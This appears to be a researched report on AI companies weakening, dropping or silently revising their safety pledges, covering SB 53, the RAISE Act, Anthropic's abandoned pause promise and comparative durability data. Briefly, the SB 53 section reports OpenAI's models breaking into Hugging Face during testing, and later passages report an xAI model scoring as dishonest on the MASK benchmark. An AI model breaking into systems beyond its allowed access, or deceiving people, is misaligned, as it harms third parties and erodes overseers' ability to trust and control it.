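The American penalties were originally much higher. Late amendments cut the maximum under SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives New York's earlier maximums as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California also dropped a plan for outside audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required auditors to check every year from 2030 whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

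New York may end up with the more useful rule on revisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the state's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the act. The regulator might be able to define a material modification or specify what a justification must contain. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

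### Which document the law covers

These duties apply to the framework a company publishes to comply with the law, which may not be its best-known one. In California, OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, not its better-known Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the RSP, with a promise about revisions that closely follows the wording of SB 53. If only the designated document counts, a company could weaken the other one without having to explain the change to the state.

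Anthropic's compliance framework also shows how little a changelog may reveal. In the entry for 2 March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", but did not say whether the tiers became stricter or looser. Readers could not compare the versions when Zhu looked, because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier ones from the site that hosts the document.

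### Enforcement so far

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and none appear to have become public by early December 2026. The best-known accusation came in February, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, arguing that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute was about compliance with the existing framework rather than a change to it, but it shows how an unclear pledge can protect a company even when the law makes the pledge binding.

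xAI's June 2026 revision raises a more direct question about the 30-day rule. If the law covers xAI, and if replacing a numerical limit with a general standard is a material modification, the company owed the public a justification by 30 July. Zhu was still finding no account of the revision in September. Zhu does not accuse xAI of a violation, and the company may have a defence that outsiders don't know about. xAI has also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code, so it may have given the AI Office a changelog that the public cannot see.

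SB 53 also has gaps unrelated to revisions. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. The law's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its own developer. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake.

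### Harder to weaken, or easier to watch?

The laws make it harder for a company to ignore a promise without withdrawing it. Before 2026, a developer that missed one of its own deadlines risked only embarrassment. In California it now risks a fine, and the law protects safety staff who report a violation. A developer that no longer wants to keep a promise therefore has good reason to amend its framework before breaking the promise, which gives employees, directors and reporters a chance to object.

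The laws do much less to stop a developer from making the change. Under SB 53, a developer can weaken any promise as long as its framework still describes its approach to ten required subjects, such as testing, cybersecurity and internal use. No official has to approve the change or find the reasons convincing. The developer must not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, which might deter it from describing a major weakening as a clarification. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be required to justify its changes.

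Supporters of this approach would say that lawmakers meant to leave companies free to revise their pledges. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own safety practices, and the state checks what they claim. On this view, a law that barred companies from changing any pledge would preserve early mistakes, and a public record of revisions would help legislators write better rules later.

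That argument depends on the record being good enough to use, and so far the law has not visibly improved the record. The strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. The samples are too small, and the companies too different, to show what effect the law had.

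Legal duties may sometimes weaken voluntary standards. When Microsoft cut its framework discussions from twice a year to once, it cited its regulatory obligations, and California and the EU both require only one review a year. Fines for breaking a framework also give companies a reason to avoid promises that an official could easily check. xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty six months after SB 53 took effect. It gave no explanation, and the change may be unrelated to the law, but a state lawyer would find the new standard much harder to enforce.

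Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, since a company already knows what it has edited, and it would have exposed most of the silent changes in the study. It would not help with vague promises, which a company can relax without editing them, so it would work best alongside a minimum standard for how specific a framework has to be. Ziosi and her co-authors treat the level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make.

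## Is a permitted change a broken promise?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. This broke no clear rule, because its Responsible Scaling Policy let the board amend any part of it. But for more than two years many people had understood the promise as binding, some because Anthropic employees told them it was, and the right to amend is a poor answer to them. The case is a good test of the defence that a permitted change breaks no promise, because people on both sides, including Anthropic staff, have argued about it publicly and in detail.

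### The defence as an argument

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn". Written out in full, the defence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anthropic reserved the right to revise the policy.
2. A company that uses a right it has reserved breaks nothing.
3. Therefore Anthropic broke no promise.

Anthropic did reserve the right to change its framework. It wrote in the opening paragraph of version 1.0 that the framework would "evolve over time", and it gave the board the power to approve changes. But it also said that most changes would be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or slightly modifying the tests. The only "substantial loosening" it described was the emergency response to a reckless rival.

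Someone who read this in 2023 could reasonably have expected Anthropic to change the thresholds but keep its promise to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that presenting the rewrite as a natural step for a living document would be misleading. A defender can point out that Anthropic wrote "most", which leaves room for one large change. Anthropic had also dropped the sentence about incremental updates by version 2.2, the text in force when the board acted.

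The second premise is harder to accept. Suppose a friend offers to drive you to the airport on Friday and adds that her plans might change. If her car breaks down, you have no complaint. If she cancels that morning because she would rather sleep, her warning technically covers that too, but you would be right to feel let down, because you took it to mean problems like a breakdown.

Anthropic's readers could similarly assume that its warning of changes referred to new knowledge, since the company said it would update the policy "as we learn more". By 2026 it had learned, among other things, that tests for dangerous abilities gave unclear results. It had known about competition from the start, and version 1.0 explicitly refused to let other companies' dangerous models excuse its own. The rewrite was therefore based partly on new knowledge, which readers had been told to expect, and partly on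 competition, which the original text seemed to rule out as a reason.

If instead Anthropic could revise the policy for any reason, the second premise holds, but only because Anthropic had promised very little. A company that can withdraw a commitment whenever it likes has only described its current plans. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports work on AI risk, has made this objection, arguing that Anthropic should have told people in 2023 that the policy stated its present intentions and committed it to nothing.

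### Karnofsky's case

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, rejects the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy at will. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. The policy was therefore difficult to change, but the difficulty was internal to the company, so outsiders could not see it or rely on it.

He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before joining Anthropic. By his account, the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. None of these aims required an unbreakable promise. He writes that getting companies to pause voluntarily for a substantial time was never a main goal, and he thinks it was a mistake to let the policy look like a commitment to pause unilaterally.

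Karnofsky thinks a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if its author anticipated the future well, but harder to do the right thing if not. His main example is security. People generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require protection against theft by states once models reached the higher thresholds. He saw no realistic way for the company to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its work so much that the effect would be similar. He expected a pause by Anthropic alone to make it look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

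He also wanted the people who assessed the models to stop feeling pressure to find that a model had not crossed a higher threshold. He felt that pressure himself, though he doesn't believe it led to unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky asks critics to judge whether the new policy is better than the old one, without presuming that any loosening is wrong. He worries that companies will otherwise be afraid to admit mistakes. If he had known that people would treat later loosening as dishonourable, he would have argued for a much less ambitious first version.

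Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and had committed to pause on its own, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He works for the company and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so readers have reason to allow for his interest when he defends it and to give more weight to what he concedes.

He argues strongly on whether Anthropic was right to change course, but says much less about what the company owed to people who had believed the old text. Even if Anthropic was right to cancel the promise, it could still owe them an apology for having made it.

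### The critics' case

The best-known critics agree with part of this. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he says the company should never have published it and should answer for breaking it. Mowshowitz writes that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to pause senselessly just because it once said it would.

Their case starts from the text of version 1.0, in which Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" if one proved necessary, and to keep supplying customers with its existing models in the meantime. A reader would naturally assume that a company planning its finances around a pause was serious about pausing.

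Staff reinforced this reading. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a way for the company to bind itself in advance. In a public exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the document. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the text showed where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. His words can be read that way, but few people who read the exchange in 2023 would have thought that the lines might disappear.

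The critics also argue that a company whose promise depends on its rivals can write that condition into the promise. METR suggested such a clause in 2023. It would let a developer continue if other companies' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first version had only the much narrower emergency exception.

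Williams and Freund reply that all of Anthropic's commitments were "conditional in principle", because the company later added a broader exception. This helps Anthropic less than it seems, because it never invoked that exception, and a promise with a stated exception can still be firm in every other case.

### Three different charges

Critics often combine three accusations that need different evidence. Anthropic could be guilty of one and innocent of the others.

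| Charge | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic breached the text | An act that broke a rule while the rule was in force | Records showing that it followed the rule, or properly changed it first |
| Anthropic created a false impression | Statements that made the promise sound firmer than it was, and signs that the company knew how people took them | Prominent corrections, made before people relied on the promise |
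| Anthropic revised the pledge just before it would bind | Signs that the company expected to have to pause soon and acted for that reason | Drafts or minutes showing an earlier decision or a different reason |

There is no public evidence that Anthropic broke the text of its pause rule by training or releasing a model while the rule was in force. Amodei and the board approved the new version unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of TIME's report. The board also had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving it, and outsiders would need internal records to confirm that it did.

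There is a better case that Anthropic broke its promise in version 2.2 to log "any differences" between versions, since Zhu found 27 silent changes in version 3.0. Anthropic could say that calling the new version a comprehensive rewrite was enough, but that is a generous reading of the promise. So although Anthropic was allowed to make the changes, it may have broken its own rule about logging them.

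The charge that Anthropic gave a false impression of how binding its commitments were has the most support, much of it from people who work there or favour the rewrite. Karnofsky's concession supports it, and so does a comment Mowshowitz quotes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement. Thomas wrote that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself in the criticism. Williams and Freund, who also came round to the change, say that Anthropic failed to correct the impression.

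Journalists had understood the pledge the same way. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a "binary trigger", under which the company would stop training at a particular threshold unless it could be certain of safety.

It is less clear how much harm the impression did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had used the firmer reading to dismiss critics and to recruit people worried about safety. He said it had also helped the company argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas accepted that the policy played some part in recruitment but disagreed about regulation, because he thought the pledges were meant to make binding rules more likely by showing that they could work.

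Karnofsky has said he is surprised by how few specifics he has seen about who promised what, and who made important plans because of it. That is a fair challenge, since a private conversation recalled years later is weak evidence on its own. But the lack of specifics mostly affects the estimate of how much damage Anthropic did. The company could have given a false impression even if nobody changed jobs because of it.

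The charge also doesn't require anyone to have lied. Employees who told Habryka that the policy bound the company may well have believed it. Some outsiders, such as the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, say they never found the policy credible. Their scepticism shows that a wary reader could see the risk, but it doesn't make the company's stronger statements accurate.

Anthropic has partly admitted the charge that its timing was convenient. It said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. Karnofsky adds that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. He thought only something like a pause could meet the requirements, so the company expected the promise to become very burdensome and changed it before that happened.

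"Just before" is harder to establish. Only two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic was struggling to rule out the next research threshold, but that threshold alone would probably not have forced a pause. The rewrite was also well advanced by then. Thomas says many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, more than a year before its release, so Anthropic was not reacting to one awkward test result.

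Karnofsky also argues that waiting until the last moment to announce the change would have sent a worse signal, because other developers would have concluded that such promises lapse once they become inconvenient. Mowshowitz agrees that announcing it early showed more integrity than quietly breaking the promise later would have.

The early start weakens the criticism of Anthropic's timing but strengthens the criticism that it gave a false impression. If staff were discussing the rewrite in January 2025, the company spent a year considering whether to drop the promise while still presenting it to the public. In May 2025 it published version 2.2, which still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Companies discuss many drafts that they never adopt, and Mowshowitz says he has confirmed that the board approved this one only "very recently".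 Even so, Anthropic could have added a sentence to version 2.2 saying that the pause rule was under review.

### How the law treats similar promises

Contract lawyers call a promise illusory if it leaves the speaker entirely free not to perform. American courts won't enforce a promise such as "I will buy your car if I feel like it." They have applied the same idea to clauses that let a company revise its terms. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause because Blockbuster, a video rental chain, could change its terms at any time, and nothing stopped it from applying the changes to earlier disputes. Courts are more willing to enforce terms that a company can change only after giving notice and only for the future.

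Anthropic's power to amend had some limits of this kind, including board approval and a promise to publish changes before they took effect. A court might therefore not call the policy an illusory promise. A lawsuit would probably still fail, because the public gave Anthropic nothing in exchange for the policy, so there was no contract. An employee who took a job because of the pledge could try to argue that the law protects people who rely on a promise, but would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on a document the company could rewrite.

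The doctrine is still a useful test of the defence. It excuses the speaker by treating the words as no promise at all, so a company that defends itself this way can hardly keep claiming credit for making a commitment.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, applies a test closer to the second charge. Under its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC considers the overall impression and doesn't have to prove intent. Accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline. Anthropic's notice was more prominent than small print because it appeared in the first paragraph of version 1.0, but a general warning about change might not outweigh repeated assurances that the company would pause.

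The FTC has also objected to quiet changes of terms. In 2004 it settled a case alleging that Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, had loosened its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information customers had already provided. In February 2024 FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to make freer use of customers' data could be unfair or deceptive. Anthropic announced the end of its pause promise openly, so this concern applies more to the silent changes that Zhu found.

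No court appears to have ruled that an AI safety pledge is an illusory promise, and the FTC does not appear to have brought a deception case over one. A deception case would be difficult because the FTC protects consumers, while the people most likely to have relied on Anthropic's promise were employees, policymakers and critics. The agency would have to show that the pledge also mattered to customers, such as businesses that chose Claude partly for Anthropic's reputation for safety.

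### Does dropping a promise openly reward overpromising?

Anthropic could keep its promise and pause, keep it and use the exception for dangerous rivals, or drop it openly. Williams and Freund prefer the last option but still see a real loss in it. They think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. If Anthropic instead admitted in a report that the risk was unacceptably high but still justified releasing a model, it would not provoke the same reaction. The loss troubled them less because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

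This comparison is persuasive about the choice in 2026, but it leaves out the choice in 2023. Suppose two companies wrote their first safety frameworks that year. One promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind, and won praise, job applicants and a hearing from lawmakers. The other promised only what it expected to deliver, and attracted little attention. Three years later, the first company drops its promise, explains why, and earns some credit for honesty. The second gets no such credit because it has no promise it needs to drop. If outsiders judge each decision only when a company makes it, the first company does better both times, and others will learn to promise too much.

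Karnofsky could answer that the ambitious promise did some good while it lasted. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to certain kinds of misuse without a very similar policy. But he attributes most of that effect to having a public goal that the leadership supported, so that anyone who endangered it met resistance inside the company. If he is right, Anthropic could have published the same thresholds as goals in 2023, explained that it might carry on if its rivals did, and kept much of the benefit. It would have received less goodwill from people who wanted a guarantee, but it had no good claim to that extra goodwill.

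Outsiders can discourage overpromising without demanding that companies keep bad promises. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to be open about the change but should still lose some trust over it. He objected when Kaplan said that the company was "committed to doing as well or better" if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing on catastrophic risk. He argued that because Anthropic had just withdrawn one commitment, it should describe its plans as things it is "intending" to do. Williams and Freund are more hopeful and think Anthropic may rebuild trust if it follows through on the new policy. Mowshowitz has promised that if the company ever accepts a long and costly pause, he will say publicly that he was wrong.

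## Which wordings lasted

The wording of a pledge has been a poor guide to how long it lasts. The four longest-lived pledges in the table below all had a hedge or a qualifier, while several firm-looking bans and limits lasted no more than a year and a half. This doesn't show that hedging helps a pledge last, because the four are also the oldest, three of them cover the same kind of product, and those three may never have conflicted with anything the company wanted to do.

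### The cases side by side

The table shows how many calendar months passed from when a company made a pledge until the company weakened or dropped it. If the pledge still stands, the count runs to the latest month with evidence that it does.

| Pledge | Kind of wording | Made | Outcome | Months | First test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates accepted norms | Bans with qualifiers, later a revision clause | June 2018 | Deleted February 2025 | 80 | Held, October 2018 |
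| Google Cloud: no general-purpose facial recognition | Vague temporal hedge, scope limit | December 2018 | Standing August 2026 | 92 | None known |
| Amazon: no police use of Rekognition | One year, then "until further notice" | June 2020 | Standing May 2026, with a narrower scope | 71 | None known |
| Microsoft: no facial recognition for US police | Until-clause | June 2020 | Standing June 2026, with a reworded condition | 72 | None known |
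| OpenAI: no "military and warfare" uses | Flat ban | By 2023 | Deleted January 2024 | Start date unclear | Failed |
| Anthropic: no weapons work | Flat ban, with an exception clause from June 2024 | 2023 | Standing November 2026 | At least 35 | None known |
| Fifteen companies, later sixteen: White House commitments | Until-clause, weak verb | July 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic: evaluations every three months | Fixed deadline | September 2023 | Lengthened October 2024 | 13 | Failed, by three days |
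| Anthropic: define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Firm promise | September 2023 | Dropped March 2025 | 18 | Dropped shortly before |
| Anthropic: pause if safety falls behind | Firm promise, exception clause, revision clause | September 2023 | Dropped February 2026 | 29 | Dropped before any test |
| Meta: "Do not release" high-risk models | Flat ban | February 2025 | Loosened April 2026 | 14 | None known |
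| OpenAI: halt development of Critical models until safeguards are specified | Firm rule, competitor clause | By April 2025 | Standing September 2026 | At least 17 | Largely held, August 2026 |
| xAI: no system that is dishonest half the time or more on MASK | Numerical limit | August 2025 | Dropped June 2026 | 10 | Failed, August 2025 |
| Anthropic: no personalised campaign targeting | Flat ban | September 2025 | Dropped November 2026 | 14 | None known |
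| Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons for the Pentagon | Contract terms | By autumn 2025 | Standing, but the contract is lost | At least 12 | Held, February 2026 |

Some of these figures depend on what counts as weakening. Anthropic widened the exception to its pause commitment in October 2024. If that counts, the pledge lasted 13 months. Sixteen days after Amazon announced its pledge, its service terms were narrower than the announcement.

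The figures also measure how long the text lasted, and a company can stop following a pledge long before it removes the text. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, a week after publishing its limit on dishonesty. The model scored 71.9% on MASK, above the limit of 50%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding, but the framework sentence that Zhu quotes covers "system deployment" and makes no exception for coding models. The limit stayed in the document for another ten months. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

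Six of the pledges have clearly faced a first test, and three of them held. The three that failed were a flat ban, a fixed deadline and a numerical limit, and failures are easiest to see in pledges worded in these ways.

### The pledges nobody wrote about

Most of these cases are well known because a pledge changed. Reporters write about it when OpenAI deletes a ban, but they have little reason to report that a company left its wording unchanged for another year. A list drawn from news coverage will therefore make pledges look less durable than they are.

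Counting only the abandoned pledges that reporters notice will also distort comparisons between kinds of wording. Suppose companies make 50 specific pledges and 50 vague ones, and abandon ten of each. If reporters notice nine of the abandoned specific pledges and two of the vague ones, specific pledges will seem to fail 18% of the time and vague ones 4%, though the true rate for both is 20%.

The facial recognition pledges lasted, but they aren't a random sample either, because campaigners and journalists kept checking on them. Zhu's study of safety frameworks best corrects for this, because it covered every commitment, whether or not anyone had complained about it. Zhu's counts add up to 536 earlier commitments across twelve revisions. The companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or 43%. The other 57% stayed the same or became stronger, a much higher survival rate than the famous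 cases suggest.

The share of earlier commitments that companies weakened, removed or relocated varied widely. It was 81% in version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, 15% in Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision and 22% in Meta's 2026 rewrite. Small revisions weaken fewer commitments, and Zhu left most of Anthropic's small revisions out of the main count. The one Zhu checked separately, from version 3.0 to 3.1, weakened only four of about sixty commitments. The overall figure also doesn't measure how many of the commitments that lasted ever burdened the company.

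Five of the twelve developers have never issued a second version of their frameworks: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia. By September 2026 every promise in those documents had lasted at least 19 months. This may be partly because a company that has promised very little has little reason to revise its framework. When Stelling and colleagues graded all twelve frameworks in 2025, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Anthropic has revised its framework more often than any other developer in Zhu's collection.

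### Do flat bans outlast hedged ones?

The table counts against this idea. OpenAI deleted its flat ban on military uses, Anthropic dropped its ban on campaign targeting after 14 months, and Meta loosened its "Do not release" pledge, also after 14 months. Amazon's pledge was supposed to end after one year but is still in force after almost six.

Meta's case is less clear. Its new rule lets it deploy a high-risk model only if it has strong evidence that the safeguards can resist attack and bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Zhu counts this as a change in both directions. The best evidence that flat bans can last is Anthropic's ban on weapons work, which has been in place since 2023 and has become more detailed, though Anthropic has been able to make exceptions for governments since 2024. OpenAI also kept its flat ban on weapons development on the day it deleted "military and warfare",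 a flat ban with the same grammar, from the same list.

The hedged pledges have lasted longer partly because they are older, since a promise from 2023 cannot yet have lasted six years. Age doesn't explain the whole difference, because the four pledges from 2018 and 2020 were all still in place after two years, whereas Anthropic had dropped or loosened two of its four 2023 pledges within two years and widened the exception to a third pledge. The subject of the pledges probably matters more. Selling facial recognition to the police was a sideline for Amazon and Microsoft, while Anthropic's promises governed how fast it could develop its main product.

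Zhu has released the coding of all 710 entries, so someone could run a larger test of whether commitments that use "will" survive more often than ones that use "may". Zhu doesn't report that comparison, and it would need care, because a commitment that uses "may" leaves little to weaken. It would also miss a lot, because most of the material changes went beyond the verb and altered a commitment's scope, who was responsible for it or what followed from a test result.

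### Does specific wording outlast vague wording?

Specific wording has, if anything, done worse. Four companies have removed numbers from their frameworks:

- xAI dropped its limit on dishonesty.
- Google DeepMind took the "2x" out of its threshold for faster AI research after seven months.
- Naver, a South Korean internet company, had aimed to test its models every quarter, and sooner if performance rose sixfold. It abandoned that schedule after about two years, in favour of reviews based on how and where people use a system.
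- Anthropic stopped using a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, as a trigger for full testing.

Companies sometimes have a good reason to remove a number. Anthropic used a fourfold increase in compute as a trigger, but a model can become more dangerous without one, and the company replaced the trigger with reports every three to six months. It has also added numbers, such as its test of whether AI progress has doubled in speed. But a company that pledges a number commits itself before it knows whether it will like the result, so a badly chosen number soon becomes a problem.

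Google kept the vaguest parts of its principles, but a company can stop following a vague promise without changing the text. The evidence therefore counts against specific wording only if a pledge lasts as long as its words stay in the text. If a pledge lasts only while the company does what readers thought it had promised, nobody can measure how long the vague pledges lasted.

Amazon's and Microsoft's pledges are the main counterevidence. Each named a recognisable customer, the police, and has survived. But both companies have since changed when their pledges would end, which was the most precise part.

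### Does it help if someone else has to agree?

Anthropic's two limits on Pentagon work are the only case in the table that really tests whether needing another party's consent helps a pledge last. The limits survived, but the need for the Pentagon's consent had little to do with it, because the Pentagon was demanding their removal. They survived because Anthropic refused to remove them, and the contract ended.

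A right to refuse changes protects a pledge only if whoever holds the right wants the pledge to last. A customer that finds a restriction inconvenient will readily agree to drop it. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions on the Pentagon, and the Pentagon is unlikely to have objected. It would be better to give the right to someone the pledge protects, or to a body whose job is to defend the pledge. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to this, but the board only had to consult the Trust before withdrawing the promise to pause.

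Amazon, Microsoft and Google could have ended their facial recognition pledges at any time but have not. This suggests that a pledge can last even when a company needs no outside consent to change it.

### Does pressure matter more than wording?

This idea fits many of the cases. OpenAI rewrote its military ban when it wanted national security work. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when it expected keeping it to become extremely costly. The facial recognition pledges have probably cost the companies little.

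Financial pressure poorly explains which pledges lasted, because the pledges that held had more money at stake than the one that failed. Google dropped out of bidding for a contract worth up to $10 billion and cited its principles, though it also lacked some of the required certifications. Anthropic kept its two limits when it thought this could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. OpenAI gave up its ban to do work that included open-source security tools for DARPA, and its later Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million.

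A proper test of the hypothesis would need an estimate, made before each company decided, of what it would lose by keeping its pledge. Without one, anyone can redefine the pressure after seeing the result, and no case could count against the hypothesis. For example, a defender could say, perhaps correctly, that OpenAI was thinking about the whole defence market and that Anthropic gained customers and recruits by refusing.

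Public attention fits the outcomes of the six tested pledges better. Google left the bidding four months after it published its principles, following a staff revolt. Anthropic refused the Pentagon in front of the national press, and OpenAI slowed its work on Astra soon after an embarrassing security breach. By contrast, OpenAI deleted its military ban without an announcement, Anthropic missed its evaluation deadline in private, and xAI broke its limit with a coding model that few people would have thought to check for honesty. Still, it is easy to find a pattern in six cases after the fact. Anthropic's promise to pause also didn't last, even though it was among the industry's best-known safety pledges.

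### The same words at sixteen companies

The companies that made the White House commitments all signed much the same text. If wording largely decided what a company did, their records of keeping them should look similar.

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text, such as limiting access to model weights to staff who need it. A company scored one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024, and zero for the others. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the full team settled the rest.

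The average score was 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI scored highest (83.3%) and Apple lowest (13.3%), though Apple signed a year after the first group and so had less time to publish anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September, even though both groups had at least 15 months. The gap is hard to attribute to wording, because the White House changed little between the two rounds except which models the commitments covered.

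The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 22.9% (the paper's abstract gives 17%, which does not match its results section). They averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which surprised Wang and colleagues because a company that offers a reward normally wants people to know about it. Both commitments were among the more concrete ones, so concrete wording did not guarantee a good score.

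The highest average score, 92.2%, was for marking audio and images as AI-generated. Half of the companies made no models that generate audio or images, and many of them received the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%.

These scores measure imperfectly whether companies kept their word, because they depend on what each company chose to publish. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company with a strict programme for catching insiders who steal model weights would have scored zero if it kept the programme secret, even for good reason. Large companies with big communications teams may also document more of what they do, which could explain part of the gap between the two groups.

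The method can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show whether a company acted because of the commitments. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for instance, but companies also have a reason to do this as advertising.

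### A prediction from 2024

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that responsible scaling policies, on their own, "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, they reasoned that training runs cost billions of dollars and that the investors and cloud companies that pay for them will not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. Even a developer that cares about safety, they argued, has to behave like any other business or lose the money it needs to stay at the frontier.

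Hermle and Leicht's prediction held up in its most important case. Nineteen months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, citing competition among its reasons. It had never paused anything under that promise. The prediction was more accurate than the view, held by some people in 2024, that the policy was a binding constraint.

The prediction that companies would easily discard inconvenient pledges was too strong. The rewrite took a year of internal argument, and most of what companies had promised was not discarded. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, and Zhu's figures show that, on average, more than half of all commitments survived each revision. The clearest counterexample is OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to hold back its largest planned training run, which was certainly inconvenient. However, a delay of a few weeks is a mild test, and no developer has yet accepted a long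 one.

It is also uncertain whether Hermle and Leicht were right about the cause. Karnofsky mainly argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little. No public evidence shows that investors demanded the change, though they may not have needed to if everyone at the company already knew what investors wanted. An outsider can't easily distinguish a company that gives in to its investors from one that has honestly concluded that stopping alone would be pointless.

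The prediction doesn't cover cases where a company keeps an inconvenient rule but reads it narrowly. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that it had run further evaluations before the launch. A week after the release, it published a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google may well have done the necessary tests, but users could not have known that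 when they started using the updated Deep Think.

Gallagher concludes that companies tend to change or break commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The cases support this, but they come from a project that looks for changes and violations, so they can't show how often companies kept their commitments.

### What happened to climate targets

AI pledges are too new to have a reliable failure rate, but corporate climate targets offer a rough comparison. Like AI safety frameworks, these targets are mostly promises about harm to the public that companies write for themselves.

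*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) covers 1,041 firms whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 633 (60.8%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) missed them. The remaining 320 (30.7%) had stopped mentioning their targets by 2021 and never disclosed the result.

Some of those 320 had replaced their old target with a more ambitious one. But of those whose results could be worked out from their reported emissions, 63.2% would have missed the old target. If that share held for all 320, about 28% of all the firms studied fell short, more than three times the share that officially failed. Counting only the open failures would badly underestimate the problem, much as relying on AI companies' changelogs would underestimate how many promises had weakened.

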